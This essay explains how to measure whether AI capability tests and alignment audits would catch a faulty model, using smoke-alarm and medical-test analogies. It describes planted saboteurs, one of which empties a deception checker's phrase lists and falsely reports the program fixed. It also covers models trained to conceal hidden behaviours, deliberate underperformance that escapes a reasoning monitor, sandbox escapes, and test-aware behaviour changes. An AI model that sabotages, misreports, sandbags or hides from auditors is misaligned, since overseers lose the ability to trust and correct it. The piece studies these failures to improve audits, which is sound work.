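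The shortage of known positives is sometimes temporary. OpenAI says Astra is its first model to reach the company's highest level of cybersecurity capability. During testing, it found and exploited two previously unknown flaws in real software. The software's maintainers can confirm the flaws without relying on OpenAI's grader, so testers of later models now have a known positive. But Astra may be too strong to be a good one, because a procedure that detects it might still miss a model that is only just dangerous. Astra got a full score on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on a web browser's code, even at the lowest effort OpenAI tried, though OpenAI suspects that memory of published flaws inflated the score.

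Until a suitable reference model exists, developers can check parts of the procedure by having an expert attempt the task with the same instructions and tools as the model. If the expert succeeds, the task is possible and the grader accepts at least one solution. But experts may fail too. On one of OpenAI's virology tests, 36 specialists averaged 22%. In such cases, developers need another kind of check.

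Testers can also give the model step-by-step guidance, as OpenAI did in some runs of a test in which Astra had to escape from a restricted computing environment. If a model succeeds with guidance and fails without it, the tools and the grader must be working, and the model probably lacks the ability to find the steps by itself. ExploitBench provides similar information by awarding credit for 16 separate achievements, from reaching the faulty code to taking control of the program. If a model gets through the first twelve, the test setup works at least that far, and the model may be close to succeeding.

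Another check is further training on similar tasks. If a little training turns failure into success, the model probably had most of the ability already, and an attacker who could train it might bring that ability out too. Success after long training is harder to interpret, because the training may have created the ability. Failure after a serious attempt at training is much stronger evidence of inability than failure with prompts alone. OpenAI accepts that its results are only a lower limit on what Astra can do, and lists fine-tuning, a form of further training, among the methods that might bring out more.

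Most of these checks assume that the model performs as well as it can. Kaur points out that if the tested model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the success rate of a reference model will make the procedure look more sensitive than it is. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a set of multiple-choice questions and to hide this, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes.

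## Alignment audits tried on models with planted faults

A capability test measures what a model can do, while an alignment audit looks for unwanted things it might do, such as sabotaging its owner's work or secretly favouring one country. Developers rarely have a model that they know developed such a fault naturally, so they train the fault into one. Researchers call the resulting model a *model organism*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

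In a *blind auditing game*, one team trains the models and another investigates them without knowing how they were trained. The game provides evidence about the audit's sensitivity, but it provides evidence about the false-alarm rate only if some of the models are sound and the investigators have to tell which.

### One faulty model and four teams

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early game of this kind, which Samuel Marks and colleagues ran with a single faulty model. Developers train chatbots partly by having another AI, called a reward model, score their answers. The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe containing chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models make these mistakes, and trained it to exploit 47 of them.

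The model exploited mistakes it had not practised on, so it seemed to have learned to seek high scores in general. This showed that the planting had worked, so the model could serve as a known positive. The researchers also trained the model never to admit why it behaved as it did.

Four teams then investigated, knowing that something was wrong with the model but not what. After a period of open investigation, the organisers showed them one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. Three teams answered correctly. The fourth was the only one without access to the model's training data.

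The successful teams had all found the small part of the training data that described the reward models' mistakes. In the fastest team, one researcher found it in 90 minutes with a tool that picks out concepts in the model's internal activity. Anthropic later discovered that searching the data for text about unintended AI behaviour worked equally well. The company warns that a real fault may not have documents that explain it, and advises against drawing strong conclusions from how the teams compared.

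All three teams with access to the training data found the fault, and the one team without it did not. An outside auditor who isn't given the data is in the fourth team's position. All four teams examined the same model, so the three successes show that different people could find this fault, not that they would find others. No team was given a sound model, so the exercise couldn't show how often auditors would report a fault that wasn't there.

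### Three saboteurs and two benign models

Anthropic uses Claude models to write research code and to help train and assess later models, so a model that wanted to harm the company would have many opportunities. Anthropic has cited its pre-release audits as evidence that its models are unlikely to do so. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an audit would detect a saboteur that did not try to hide from the auditors.

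They began with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about Anthropic's internal work. To make each saboteur, they instructed this model to sabotage Anthropic and let it plan in private. They then deleted the instructions and plans, and trained a copy of the model on the remaining responses. For one saboteur, they asked for as much damage as possible. For the other two, they asked for subtle damage, although some of the resulting examples were still blatant. They also trained one of those two on invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing it behave unethically.

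The two benign models were the starting model and a copy trained on documents based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. The researchers confirmed on new tasks that all three saboteurs sometimes blatantly sabotaged Anthropic's work and that the benign models never did. On coding tasks from ordinary users, the two subtler saboteurs committed blatant sabotage less than 1% of the time.

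An automated auditing agent then tested the models in invented situations, using the same settings as a real audit. It started from about 700 instructions and produced about 2,100 transcripts. Samuel Bowman, a co-author who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to sabotage Anthropic at over 97% for the saboteurs and less than 50% for the benign models.

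Some of the evidence was very plain. One saboteur had to repair a crashing program that checks AI models' output for signs of deception. It stopped the crash by emptying the lists of phrases the program searched for, then reported that the program was fixed. Another refused to release a model without authorisation, which looked like good behaviour. But in its private reasoning, it mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considered refusing to build trust in case the request was a test.

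### How averaging hid two of the saboteurs

Working alone, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs, the one trained to do the most damage. It had also found clear evidence against the other two, and nearly always flagged their sabotage in its summaries and scores for individual transcripts. It lost that evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts into one report and a few average scores.

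An example with invented scores shows how this can happen. Suppose a saboteur acts openly in 1% of 2,100 transcripts, or 21 of them, and that each of these scores 10 for bad behaviour instead of 2. The average rises by

21 × (10 − 2)/2,100 = 0.08.

Even the benign models in this game misbehaved erratically, and more often than the Claude models Anthropic releases, so two benign models could easily differ by more than 0.08. But an auditor who sorts the transcripts by score will find the 21 near the top. Bowman found most of his evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself.

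Sorting works for a fault that is rare and blatant. It would work badly on a model that did all its work slightly worse than it could, because no single transcript would look worse than an honest mistake. An auditor would instead need to average the model's performance over tasks where its true ability was known. Treutlein and colleagues say they have not seen their automated agents carry out that kind of investigation effectively.

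The erratic benign models made the game harder than a real audit in one way. If they had behaved as well as the released version of Sonnet 4.5, the average scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs. In another way the game was easier than intended, because the saboteurs also misbehaved on some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the agent more chances to catch them.

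### What five correct answers support

The audit caught all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two benign models, but these samples are small. The calculation that engineers use for cracks gives a 95% lower bound of only 37% on the audit's sensitivity, because 0.37³ is about 5%. The 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate is 78%, because (1 − 0.78)² is also about 5%.

If both rates were at these limits, the likelihood ratio of silence would be 0.63/0.22, or 2.8, and a clean audit would be evidence that the model was a saboteur. That is very hard to believe, because an audit this bad would classify all five models correctly only once in 400 games. A more useful comparison is with an auditor who flags each model with probability q, whether or not it is a saboteur. This auditor would get all five right with probability q³(1 − q)², which is never more than 3.5%. The result is therefore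 fairly good evidence that the audit is better than guessing, but weak evidence about how much better.

A lower bound is also a poor estimate, as with surgeons who have had no deaths. Someone who started by treating every value of s and f as equally likely would now put s at 80% and f at 25% on average. At those values, a clean audit lowers the probability that a model is an open saboteur from 10% to 2.9%. Testing more models would make this result depend less on the starting assumption. The table shows what an auditor could claim after classifying every model correctly in games of different sizes.

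| Saboteurs and benign models (number of each) | Sensitivity at least | False-alarm rate at most | Likelihood ratio of silence at both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 63% | 1.7 |
| 5 | 55% | 45% | 0.82 |
| 10 | 74% | 26% | 0.35 |
| 29 | 90% | 10% | 0.11 |

With five of each, even the pessimistic ratio falls below 1. To meet the standard that engineers set for inspectors who look for cracks, an audit would have to catch 29 saboteurs out of 29.

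These calculations treat the models as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. All three saboteurs were made from the same starting model with the same basic training method, so an audit that catches one is likely to catch the others. The game also had only one auditor, who knew he was playing it.

His confidence of over 97% may not carry over to a real audit either. Evidence that moves an auditor from 50% to 97% multiplies the odds by about 32. If the auditor had started at 1%, as might be reasonable for an ordinary new model, the same evidence would have raised the probability only to 25%. An explicit statement of intent to sabotage should multiply the odds by much more than 32, but ambiguous evidence that is convincing in a game may look like a harmless oddity in a real audit. One of the benign models, for example, gave a false and misleading report while it was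 supposed to be monitoring another AI. Bowman looked for further clear examples of sabotage and found none.

The title of Treutlein and colleagues' paper claims only that an audit *can* catch an overt saboteur, and one success is enough to show that. But they also conclude that their audit "would detect if current Claude models were overtly trying to sabotage Anthropic". This is a claim of high sensitivity, which three successes alone cannot establish.

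The transcripts support the conclusion better than the count does. Bowman found several clear examples of sabotage by each saboteur, so he could have missed some and still reached the right answer. A real audit is also more thorough than the one in the game. The conclusion is therefore reasonable for models that sabotage as openly as these three did. It does not extend to a model that conceals its aims, and Treutlein and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work.

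Some games have already included models that are harder to catch. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, reports that blinded investigators could not reliably distinguish models trained to deliberately underperform from benign ones.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Human auditors are expensive, and they can't repeat an audit once they know what fault was planted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an AI investigator that starts each audit with no memory of earlier ones, and tests it on many more models.

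Researchers planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One version flattered its users, another subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another invented citations about AI safety. For each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it.

Sheshadri and colleagues then trained the models not to confess, using one method that rewarded evasive answers and another, called KTO, that also penalised confessions. They had planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, and they concealed each version in two ways, which produced 56 models. Before this training, the models trained on documents confessed in reply to about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations in reply to about 9%. The researchers report that KTO reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

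The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeded if another AI judged any of them correct. The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool had a helper model write many opening passages, which the model being examined continued as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot.

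Success depended heavily on how the researchers trained the models. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for the easiest group, which learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. It was 22.2% for the hardest group, which learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training, KTO. The best tool reached 86.6% in the easiest group, but no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points in the hardest.

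A developer who tried the best tool only on the easiest group would therefore think it was a very good detector. If there were no false alarms, a negative result would lower a 10% prior probability of a fault to 1.5% at a sensitivity of 86.6%, but only to 8% at a sensitivity of 22.2%. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind of training best matches the difficulty of auditing future models, and they recommend trying audits on models trained in many different ways.

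The averages also hide large differences between behaviours. With chat alone, the investigator found excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but found a tendency to agree with users who were wrong in only 17 of 64. When it could also read transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing agent, it found the first in 37 and the second in 41. The transcripts helped it detect agreement with users but distracted it from the concern for animal welfare. Using both methods separately would probably work better than using either alone. If their failures were independent, at least one would succeed 97% of the time for animal welfare and 74% for agreeing with users, although the investigator would have twenty guesses instead of ten.

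Because of these differences, AuditBench gives a less precise estimate than its size would normally allow. Each set of tools had 896 investigations, which would normally give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, but the 64 investigations of each behaviour tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them were 0.5 (an invented figure), the effective sample size would be about 28 and the margin about 18 points. Estimating how well an audit finds faults in general therefore requires testing more kinds of fault rather than running more investigations of the same 14.

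### Ten guesses are not a clean report

A success rate in AuditBench is not quite the same as the sensitivity in the formula for silence. The investigator had to make ten guesses whatever it found, so a failed audit produced ten wrong guesses rather than a clean report. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure false alarms.

Sensitivity and false alarms are easier to define for a single fault. Suppose a government wants to know whether a chatbot secretly favours Russia. The audit result is negative if none of the investigator's ten guesses mentions this. Sensitivity is how often the investigator names the fault in the four models that have it, and the false-alarm rate is how often the investigator names it in models that don't. Researchers could measure the false-alarm rate on the other 52 models, because they planted something else in those.

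The success rates also apply only to one rather weak investigator with a limited budget. In two-thirds of the investigations where it could have had the suspect model continue plain text without the helper, it never tried. It also sometimes misread the evidence it had. One model became increasingly enthusiastic as conversations went on, and the Petri summaries described this, but the investigator took it for flattery. As with the averages in the saboteur test, evidence can be lost between the tool that finds it and the final verdict, so researchers have to measure the sensitivity of the whole audit, not just of its tools.

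*How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of models trained to give biased answers to clinical questions. The auditor succeeded much more often with models whose written reasoning openly used the bias (the correlation was 0.79). An audit's hit rate may therefore partly reflect how often the models' reasoning reveals the planted fault, so researchers should report the two together.

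### How Anthropic uses its audits in late 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. In support, it cites Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about. The report bases this argument on the company's experience with earlier models, its experience with training designed to produce misalignment, the way it trained the models in question, and its alignment assessment.

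In Bayesian terms, the first three parts support a low prior, and the fourth adds the evidence from an audit that found nothing. This is sensible because an audit of moderate sensitivity can't justify much confidence alone. But the parts may not be independent. If earlier models seemed sound mainly because earlier audits found nothing, a blind spot in the audits would weaken both the support for the low prior and the new evidence.

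The strength of the fourth part depends on how often the assessment would catch a misaligned model. A developer could report this in a line or two by stating how many planted faults its auditors looked for, how many they found, how many sound models they wrongly flagged, and how it trained the faults in. In the January test for open sabotage, for example, auditors found all three planted faults and wrongly flagged neither of the two sound models.

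Real incidents provide known positives that nobody had to plant. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. For each such incident, a company can check whether its earlier audit of the same model found that behaviour. If not, the incident counts as a miss.

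Older models can also serve as positive controls for a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a model contained. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The test often detected this behaviour in the older models, so a complete inability to detect it is unlikely to explain the low figure for Mythos 5.2.

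However, Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If Mythos 5.2 stays in the sandbox partly because it suspects a test, the older models' results overstate the test's sensitivity, as Kaur warned reference models could.

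## Whether success on planted faults carries over to real ones

An audit that finds planted faults is useful only if it would also find the faults developers worry about. The *carry-over assumption* is that a test's sensitivity, as measured on known positives, also holds for the real cases of concern. Weber's critics made this assumption when they tested their gravitational-wave detectors with pulses of energy. It can fail even when the detector and the control both work properly, as the history of smoke alarms shows.

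### Two kinds of smoke alarm

Most home smoke alarms use one of two sensors. An ionization sensor passes a small electric current through the air and reacts when smoke particles weaken the current, while a photoelectric sensor reacts to light that the particles scatter. Flaming and smouldering fires produce different smoke, and each sensor is better at detecting one kind of fire.

NIST (2008) describes tests in which researchers burned chairs and mattresses in houses. When the furniture smouldered, photoelectric alarms sounded after an average of 37 minutes and ionization alarms after 67. In flaming fires, ionization alarms were faster, at 47 seconds compared with 94. A smouldering fire becomes dangerous slowly, so the half-hour difference matters less than it seems to. The table therefore counts an alarm as successful only if it left people at least 140 seconds to get out, the longest escape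 time NIST considered.

| Type of alarm | Smouldering fires | Flaming fires |
|---|---|---|
| Ionization | 3 of 12 (25%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| Photoelectric | 7 of 12 (58%) | 5 of 16 (31%) |

Someone who tested ionization alarms only on flaming fires would greatly overestimate how well they protect people from smouldering ones.

Cleary (2016), in *A Study on the Performance of Current Smoke Alarms*, tried 45 models on burning polyurethane foam, a common material in furniture. Laboratories had traditionally checked how sensitive an alarm was with smoke from a smouldering cotton wick, and 44 of the 45 models responded to that within the required range. But only six met new limits for both flaming and smouldering foam in all three runs. All 14 models with only an ionization sensor met the flaming limit, and 3 of them met the smouldering limit. Of the 14 with only a photoelectric sensor, 13 met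 the smouldering limit and none met the flaming one. (The fourteenth never responded in any of the room tests.)

Making toast is also an unreliable way to test an alarm. In Cleary's tests, toasting bread set off ionization alarms but no purely photoelectric ones. If toast sets off an ionization alarm, that is good evidence that the alarm isn't dead, but little evidence that it would respond promptly to a smouldering sofa.

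The committee responsible for the US standard dealt with this by adding both foam fires to the required tests. Newer alarms have to pass them, according to Mensch, Veley and Cleary (2024). AI developers can't produce a natural fault as easily as engineers can burn a piece of foam.

### Severe cases and mild ones

Doctors have a similar problem, the *spectrum effect*, in which a test performs differently in different groups of patients. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that many diseases come in degrees and every measurement has some error. A patient just past the threshold for a disease is therefore more likely to get a wrong result than one far past it. For example, a pregnancy test would look more accurate at an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, where some women are only a few days pregnant.

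Usher-Smith and colleagues use a hypothetical test for bacterial infections to show how large the effect can be. In a study comparing hospital patients known to be infected with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, the test has a sensitivity of 97% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. In the general population, these become 72% and 8%. If the prior probability of infection is 10%, a negative result lowers it to 0.3% using the hospital figures, but only to 3.3%, about ten times as high, using the population figures.

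This problem also occurs in real studies. *Diagnostic potential of extended inflammation parameters for sepsis identification* reports a sensitivity of 88.5%, but roughly estimates that it would fall to between 58% and 74% among emergency patients.

An audit that catches a model openly sabotaging its developer may still miss a model with a milder version of the same fault, just as a medical test that detects advanced disease may miss a mild case.

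### Putting a number on the doubt

Suppose an audit catches 95% of planted faults and never gives a false alarm. There is a 60% chance that this sensitivity carries over to a real fault, and if it doesn't, the audit can't detect the real fault at all. If c is the probability of carry-over, the likelihood ratio of silence is

1 − c × s = 1 − 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.43.

If success on planted faults were certain to carry over to real ones, the likelihood ratio would be 0.05, and a clean audit would lower a 10% prior probability of a fault to 0.6%. Because this is uncertain, a clean audit lowers the probability only to 4.6%.

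Making the audit better at finding planted faults lowers the ratio only slightly. Raising s from 0.95 to 0.99 lowers it from 0.43 to 0.41, whereas raising c from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers it from 0.43 to 0.24. If c stays at 0.6, repeating the audit can't bring the ratio below 0.4, just as repeating a smoke-detector test can't remove a 40% chance that the detector is broken. A single test with smoke known to be present can show that a detector works, but planting another fault can't show whether planted faults resemble real ones.

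Carry-over can also be partial. If the audit would still catch 30% of real faults in the bad case, the ratio is 0.31. These figures are invented, and a developer would need evidence about c to use the formula.

### Are there any clear examples of a deceptive model?

That evidence is especially hard to find for deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind (2025), is about *strategic deception*, in which an AI system systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. One possible detector is a *probe*, a classifier that labels a model's internal activity as honest or deceptive. Measuring a probe's sensitivity requires known positives, which are examples in which a model is definitely being deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers still lack such examples, and they give three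 reasons to doubt the existing ones.

A planted behaviour may be a reflex. A dog may whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden, without thinking about what its owner will believe, whereas a poker player who bluffs is acting on what the opponent will think. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, it is probably acting out of habit. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice has probably just learned to respond to the name.

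Other cases are harder to classify. In one experiment, a model summarised loan applications and earned rewards for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor did not detect. It may have planned to conceal its reasons, or it may only have picked up a habit of writing harsher summaries for some people.

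Another possibility is that the model is playing a role. In one prompt from MASK, a test of honesty, the model is a secret service agent with a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the president that everything was secure, but it wrote the reply like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and tone of voice. Like an actor saying something false on stage, it may not have been trying to deceive anyone. In another test, a user says that the right answer to a biology question will help them build a weapon. Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, often gave a wrong answer and then told the user it had done so deliberately, which suggests that it wasn't trying to deceive them.

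The prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very difficult to make Gemini say otherwise, whereas telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked after a MASK prompt. They conclude that Gemini had probably come to believe it was Qwen, so its false statements about itself were honest.

Wrongly labelled examples can distort a detector's measured sensitivity in either direction. Suppose a test has 100 examples labelled deceptive, of which 80 are role-play and 20 are real deception. A detector that flags all the role-play and half of the real deception will score 90%, although its true sensitivity is 50%. A detector that flags all the real deception and none of the role-play will score 20%.

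### Five ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and find them all useful but insufficient. In one, researchers would look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its motive. These are easier to produce than strategic deception, but researchers would still have to know what the model believes and whether role-play counts.

Researchers could also label examples using the model's written reasoning. When a model writes that it intends to deceive someone, the label is usually clear. But all the known positives would then contain an open statement of intent, and a detector might learn to recognise only such statements. Its measured sensitivity would not show how well it detects a model that deceives without writing down its plans.

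Fine-tuning a model to deceive lets researchers choose the fault, but the resulting deception may be only a reflex. Researchers can instead give the model a false belief by training it on invented documents. This doesn't always work, and they have to check whether the model holds the belief, as they would with any other. If they then train the model to hide the belief, they can no longer check by asking, so they would need a belief that affects what the model does as well as what it says.

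Studying models in natural settings provides more evidence, because a model's actions can contradict its statements. But natural behaviour has more possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in those settings at all.

The last option is to hope that a detector trained on simple deception will also work on more complex kinds. Smith and colleagues accept that it might, but they object that nobody can currently show that it does, and that a developer is unlikely to pause a release because of an alarm nobody has reason to trust.

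A probe trained on some examples of deception could miss others if a language model has no single internal process for lying. A chess program can often play a particular kind of attack without having any component that represents that attack, because each move comes from a general search. Deception in a language model might work in a similar way. Evidence that different lies involve the same internal process would give some reason to expect that success on planted lies carries over to real ones.

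This argument is less of a problem for tests of open misconduct. If a model disables a safety check, the damage is the same whether it acted from habit or followed a plan, so testers can label the example without knowing the motive. Smith and colleagues similarly argue that developers can measure and reduce flattery without deciding whether the model intends to deceive. Motive still affects whether success on planted faults carries over to real ones, though, because a model with a plan may change its behaviour when it expects an audit.

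### Damaged model organisms

Training a fault into a model can also change the model in other ways that make the fault easier or harder to find. *How to train your model organism* proposes checking that the model has the intended fault, keeps its general abilities, and writes and processes ordinary text much as it did before. All eleven earlier projects that the paper compares measured how often the planted behaviour occurred, but none fully measured whether the model could still hold a normal conversation.

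Planting a fault can damage a model considerably. The paper re-examines 80 models from an earlier project, each trained to follow a hidden rule in decisions such as whether to buy a car. Their scores averaged 86% of the original model's in conversation and 47% on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. Retraining them with the same rules using DPO, a method that shows a model pairs of better and worse answers, recovered much of the loss.

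A damaged model can make a good audit tool look bad. Researchers compared two models with the same planted quirk about baking cakes. Both showed the quirk about 71% of the time, but one also repeated itself in ordinary conversation. A tool that translates a model's internal activity into words found terms related to the quirk more often in the other, healthier model. Across 19 models, the tool worked better on those with more general knowledge (the correlation was 0.76).

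Damage can also make a tool look better than it is. The paper cites a finding by Minder and colleagues that narrow training can leave traces of the planted fault in a model's activity even when it processes unrelated text. A fault that developed during ordinary training might leave no such traces.

The effect of realism isn't consistent across the researchers' own 163 models, which give biased answers to medical questions. Among models biased by a patient's race, those with better medical knowledge revealed more about the bias to one tool. Among models biased by gender, those better at conversation revealed less. These are correlations, so they don't prove that realism caused the difference.

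The paper recommends DPO over training a model to imitate example answers. It also advises against routinely mixing in ordinary chat data, which made the models' written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. Its third recommendation is to average the trained model's weights with those of the original:

W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_trained.

Setting q = 1 gives the trained model, and q = 0 gives the original. In one model with an age bias, reducing q to 0.8 left the bias about as strong and recovered some of the lost medical accuracy. At 0.6 and below, the bias was too weak for the model to count as having it.

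These checks remove some obvious differences between planted and natural faults. But the planted fault can still be unlike any that would arise by accident, even if the model otherwise closely resembles the original.

People who build model organisms have pointed out that there is also a selection effect. They need to confirm that the fault is present, usually by watching the model misbehave. Their collections therefore contain mostly faults that ordinary testing can reveal, whereas developers worry most about faults it would miss. This is a particular problem for audits that rely on behaviour. An audit that examines a model's internal activity may depend less on whether the fault shows in behaviour, provided that it isn't just detecting traces of the training that planted the fault.

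### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a fire, a model may have *evaluation awareness*, which means that it recognises when someone is testing it. Let u be the probability that a faulty model recognises the audit and hides its fault as a result. An audit that would otherwise catch a fraction s of such models catches only

s × (1 − u).

With s = 0.95 and u = 0.8, the audit's sensitivity to real faults is 19%, and a clean audit lowers the probability of a fault only from 10% to 8.3%. If the models with planted faults don't try to hide them, testers will measure a sensitivity of 95% and won't notice the problem.

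Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they were likely to see various prompts in real use. All except Gemma rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less plausible than prompts from real users, and larger, newer models were generally more sceptical. Gemini 2.5 Pro also guessed each prompt author's job. It very often guessed AI safety researcher or machine-learning engineer for the MASK prompts, but seldom for the real ones.

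These answers show that Gemini could tell many test prompts from real ones, but the questions may have made the models suspicious, so we can't infer what a model notices when nobody asks. If newer models are better at recognizing test prompts, a sensitivity measured on last year's model may be too high for this year's.

Evaluation awareness also makes it harder to interpret the 3.1% rate at which Claude Mythos 5.2 reached outside Anthropic's sandbox. The model may never do this when it suspects a test. In that case, if it suspected a test in half of the scenarios, its rate in the others was 6.2%. If it suspected one in 90% of them, its rate in the others was 31%, not far below the 39% for Mythos 5. Counting the scenarios where the model says it suspects a test gives only a rough estimate of how often it does, since it may suspect one without saying so.

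Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. Testers can check whether it does by running the same scenario with more and less obvious signs of a test. Smith and colleagues mention this as a possible alternative to detecting deception directly. If the model behaves better when the signs are obvious, its behaviour in tests is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. If it behaves equally well in every version, it may be safe, or it may have recognised every version as a test.

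Researchers can also plant a fault that the model is trained to hide when there are signs it is being watched. The UK AI Security Institute's game with deliberately underperforming models was a test of this general kind, and the auditors did badly. Such a result is useful because it gives developers a more realistic estimate of a test's sensitivity to faults that models conceal.

### Sensitivity curves

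Testers can learn more about carry-over by planting faults of different strengths and plotting how often the audit finds each one. This *sensitivity curve* is like the one engineers draw for cracks of different lengths. Suppose an audit finds 95% of faults that affect one task in five, 60% of those that affect one in twenty and 15% of those that affect one in a hundred. If the audit raises no false alarms, a negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 for the most frequent faults, which makes it good evidence against them, but 0.85 for the rarest, which makes it almost no evidence.

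Researchers have run a similar test on police examiners who judge whether people are under the influence of drugs. According to *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, a laboratory study by Bigelow gave people the same drugs at different doses, and for every drug tested this way, the examiners were worse at identifying people on the lower dose. The study's headline figures came from doses three and six times the usual prescription, so they overstated how well the examiners would do with smaller ones.

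Testers could use the averaging method from *How to train your model organism* to make a series of AI models with different doses of a planted fault, by varying q, and then audit each one. They should plot the audit results against how often each model misbehaves rather than against q, because the age-biased model's behaviour barely changed between q = 1 and q = 0.8.

A curve for one kind of fault may not apply to another, so testers also need to vary the kind. They can develop an audit on some kinds of fault and then try it on kinds that the auditors have never seen. Suppose it works well on nine out of ten new kinds. A simple Bayesian estimate of the chance that it will work on the next one is

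(9 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 83%.

This estimate treats every success rate as equally likely at the start and assumes that the next fault comes from the same sort of collection as the first ten. Real faults don't come from a list that researchers thought of, so 83% is probably too high an estimate of c. It is still better than a guess, and a poor result on the new kinds would be a clear warning.

### Methods that fail for different reasons

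Another response is to combine detectors with different weaknesses. Cleary tested four alarms that had both an ionization and a photoelectric sensor, and three of them met the limits for both flaming and smouldering foam. But all four also went off too early every time the researchers grilled hamburgers. Adding a second sensor increased both sensitivity and false alarms.

Developers could audit both an AI model's behaviour and its internal activity. Suppose each audit detects 95% of planted faults and raises no false alarms. Suppose also that each has a 60% chance of detecting real faults at the same rate, and otherwise misses them all. If the two audits' chances of carrying over to real faults are independent, finding nothing in either has a likelihood ratio of 0.43², or 0.18, and lowers the probability of a fault from 10% to 2.0%. If both carry over or neither does, the ratio is 0.40 and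 the probability falls only to 4.3%, barely below the 4.6% after one audit.

Two methods tested on the same planted faults may well fail together. If the training that planted the faults left an artificial trace that both methods detect, neither will work as well on a natural fault. Developers should therefore ask what would make each method fail, rather than just count the methods. Engineers can answer that question for smoke alarms because they know how each sensor responds to smoke, but AI researchers know much less about why their tools succeed.

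### Faults that nobody planted

The most direct check on carry-over is a real fault that somebody discovers after an audit. In the earlier example, with s = 0.95 and c = 0.6, if the audit missed such a fault, the probability of carry-over falls from 60% to 7%. If the audit had caught the fault, carry-over would be certain, because the example assumes that the audit can't detect real faults otherwise. In practice, carry-over is rarely all or nothing, and success with one real fault may not extend to another. Even so, a single real fault can be more informative than many additional planted ones.

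To use this check, a company has to keep its original audit report, because auditors who know about the fault can't repeat the investigation fairly. A new team that hasn't heard about the fault could, but if the company has retrained the model since the incident, the training data may have included accounts of it.

A few natural faults give only a rough estimate of an audit's sensitivity. If an audit had caught six of eight, the estimate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 97%. The company would also need to count faults found by other means, such as user complaints or incident investigations. Even a careful count would leave out any fault that nobody has noticed.
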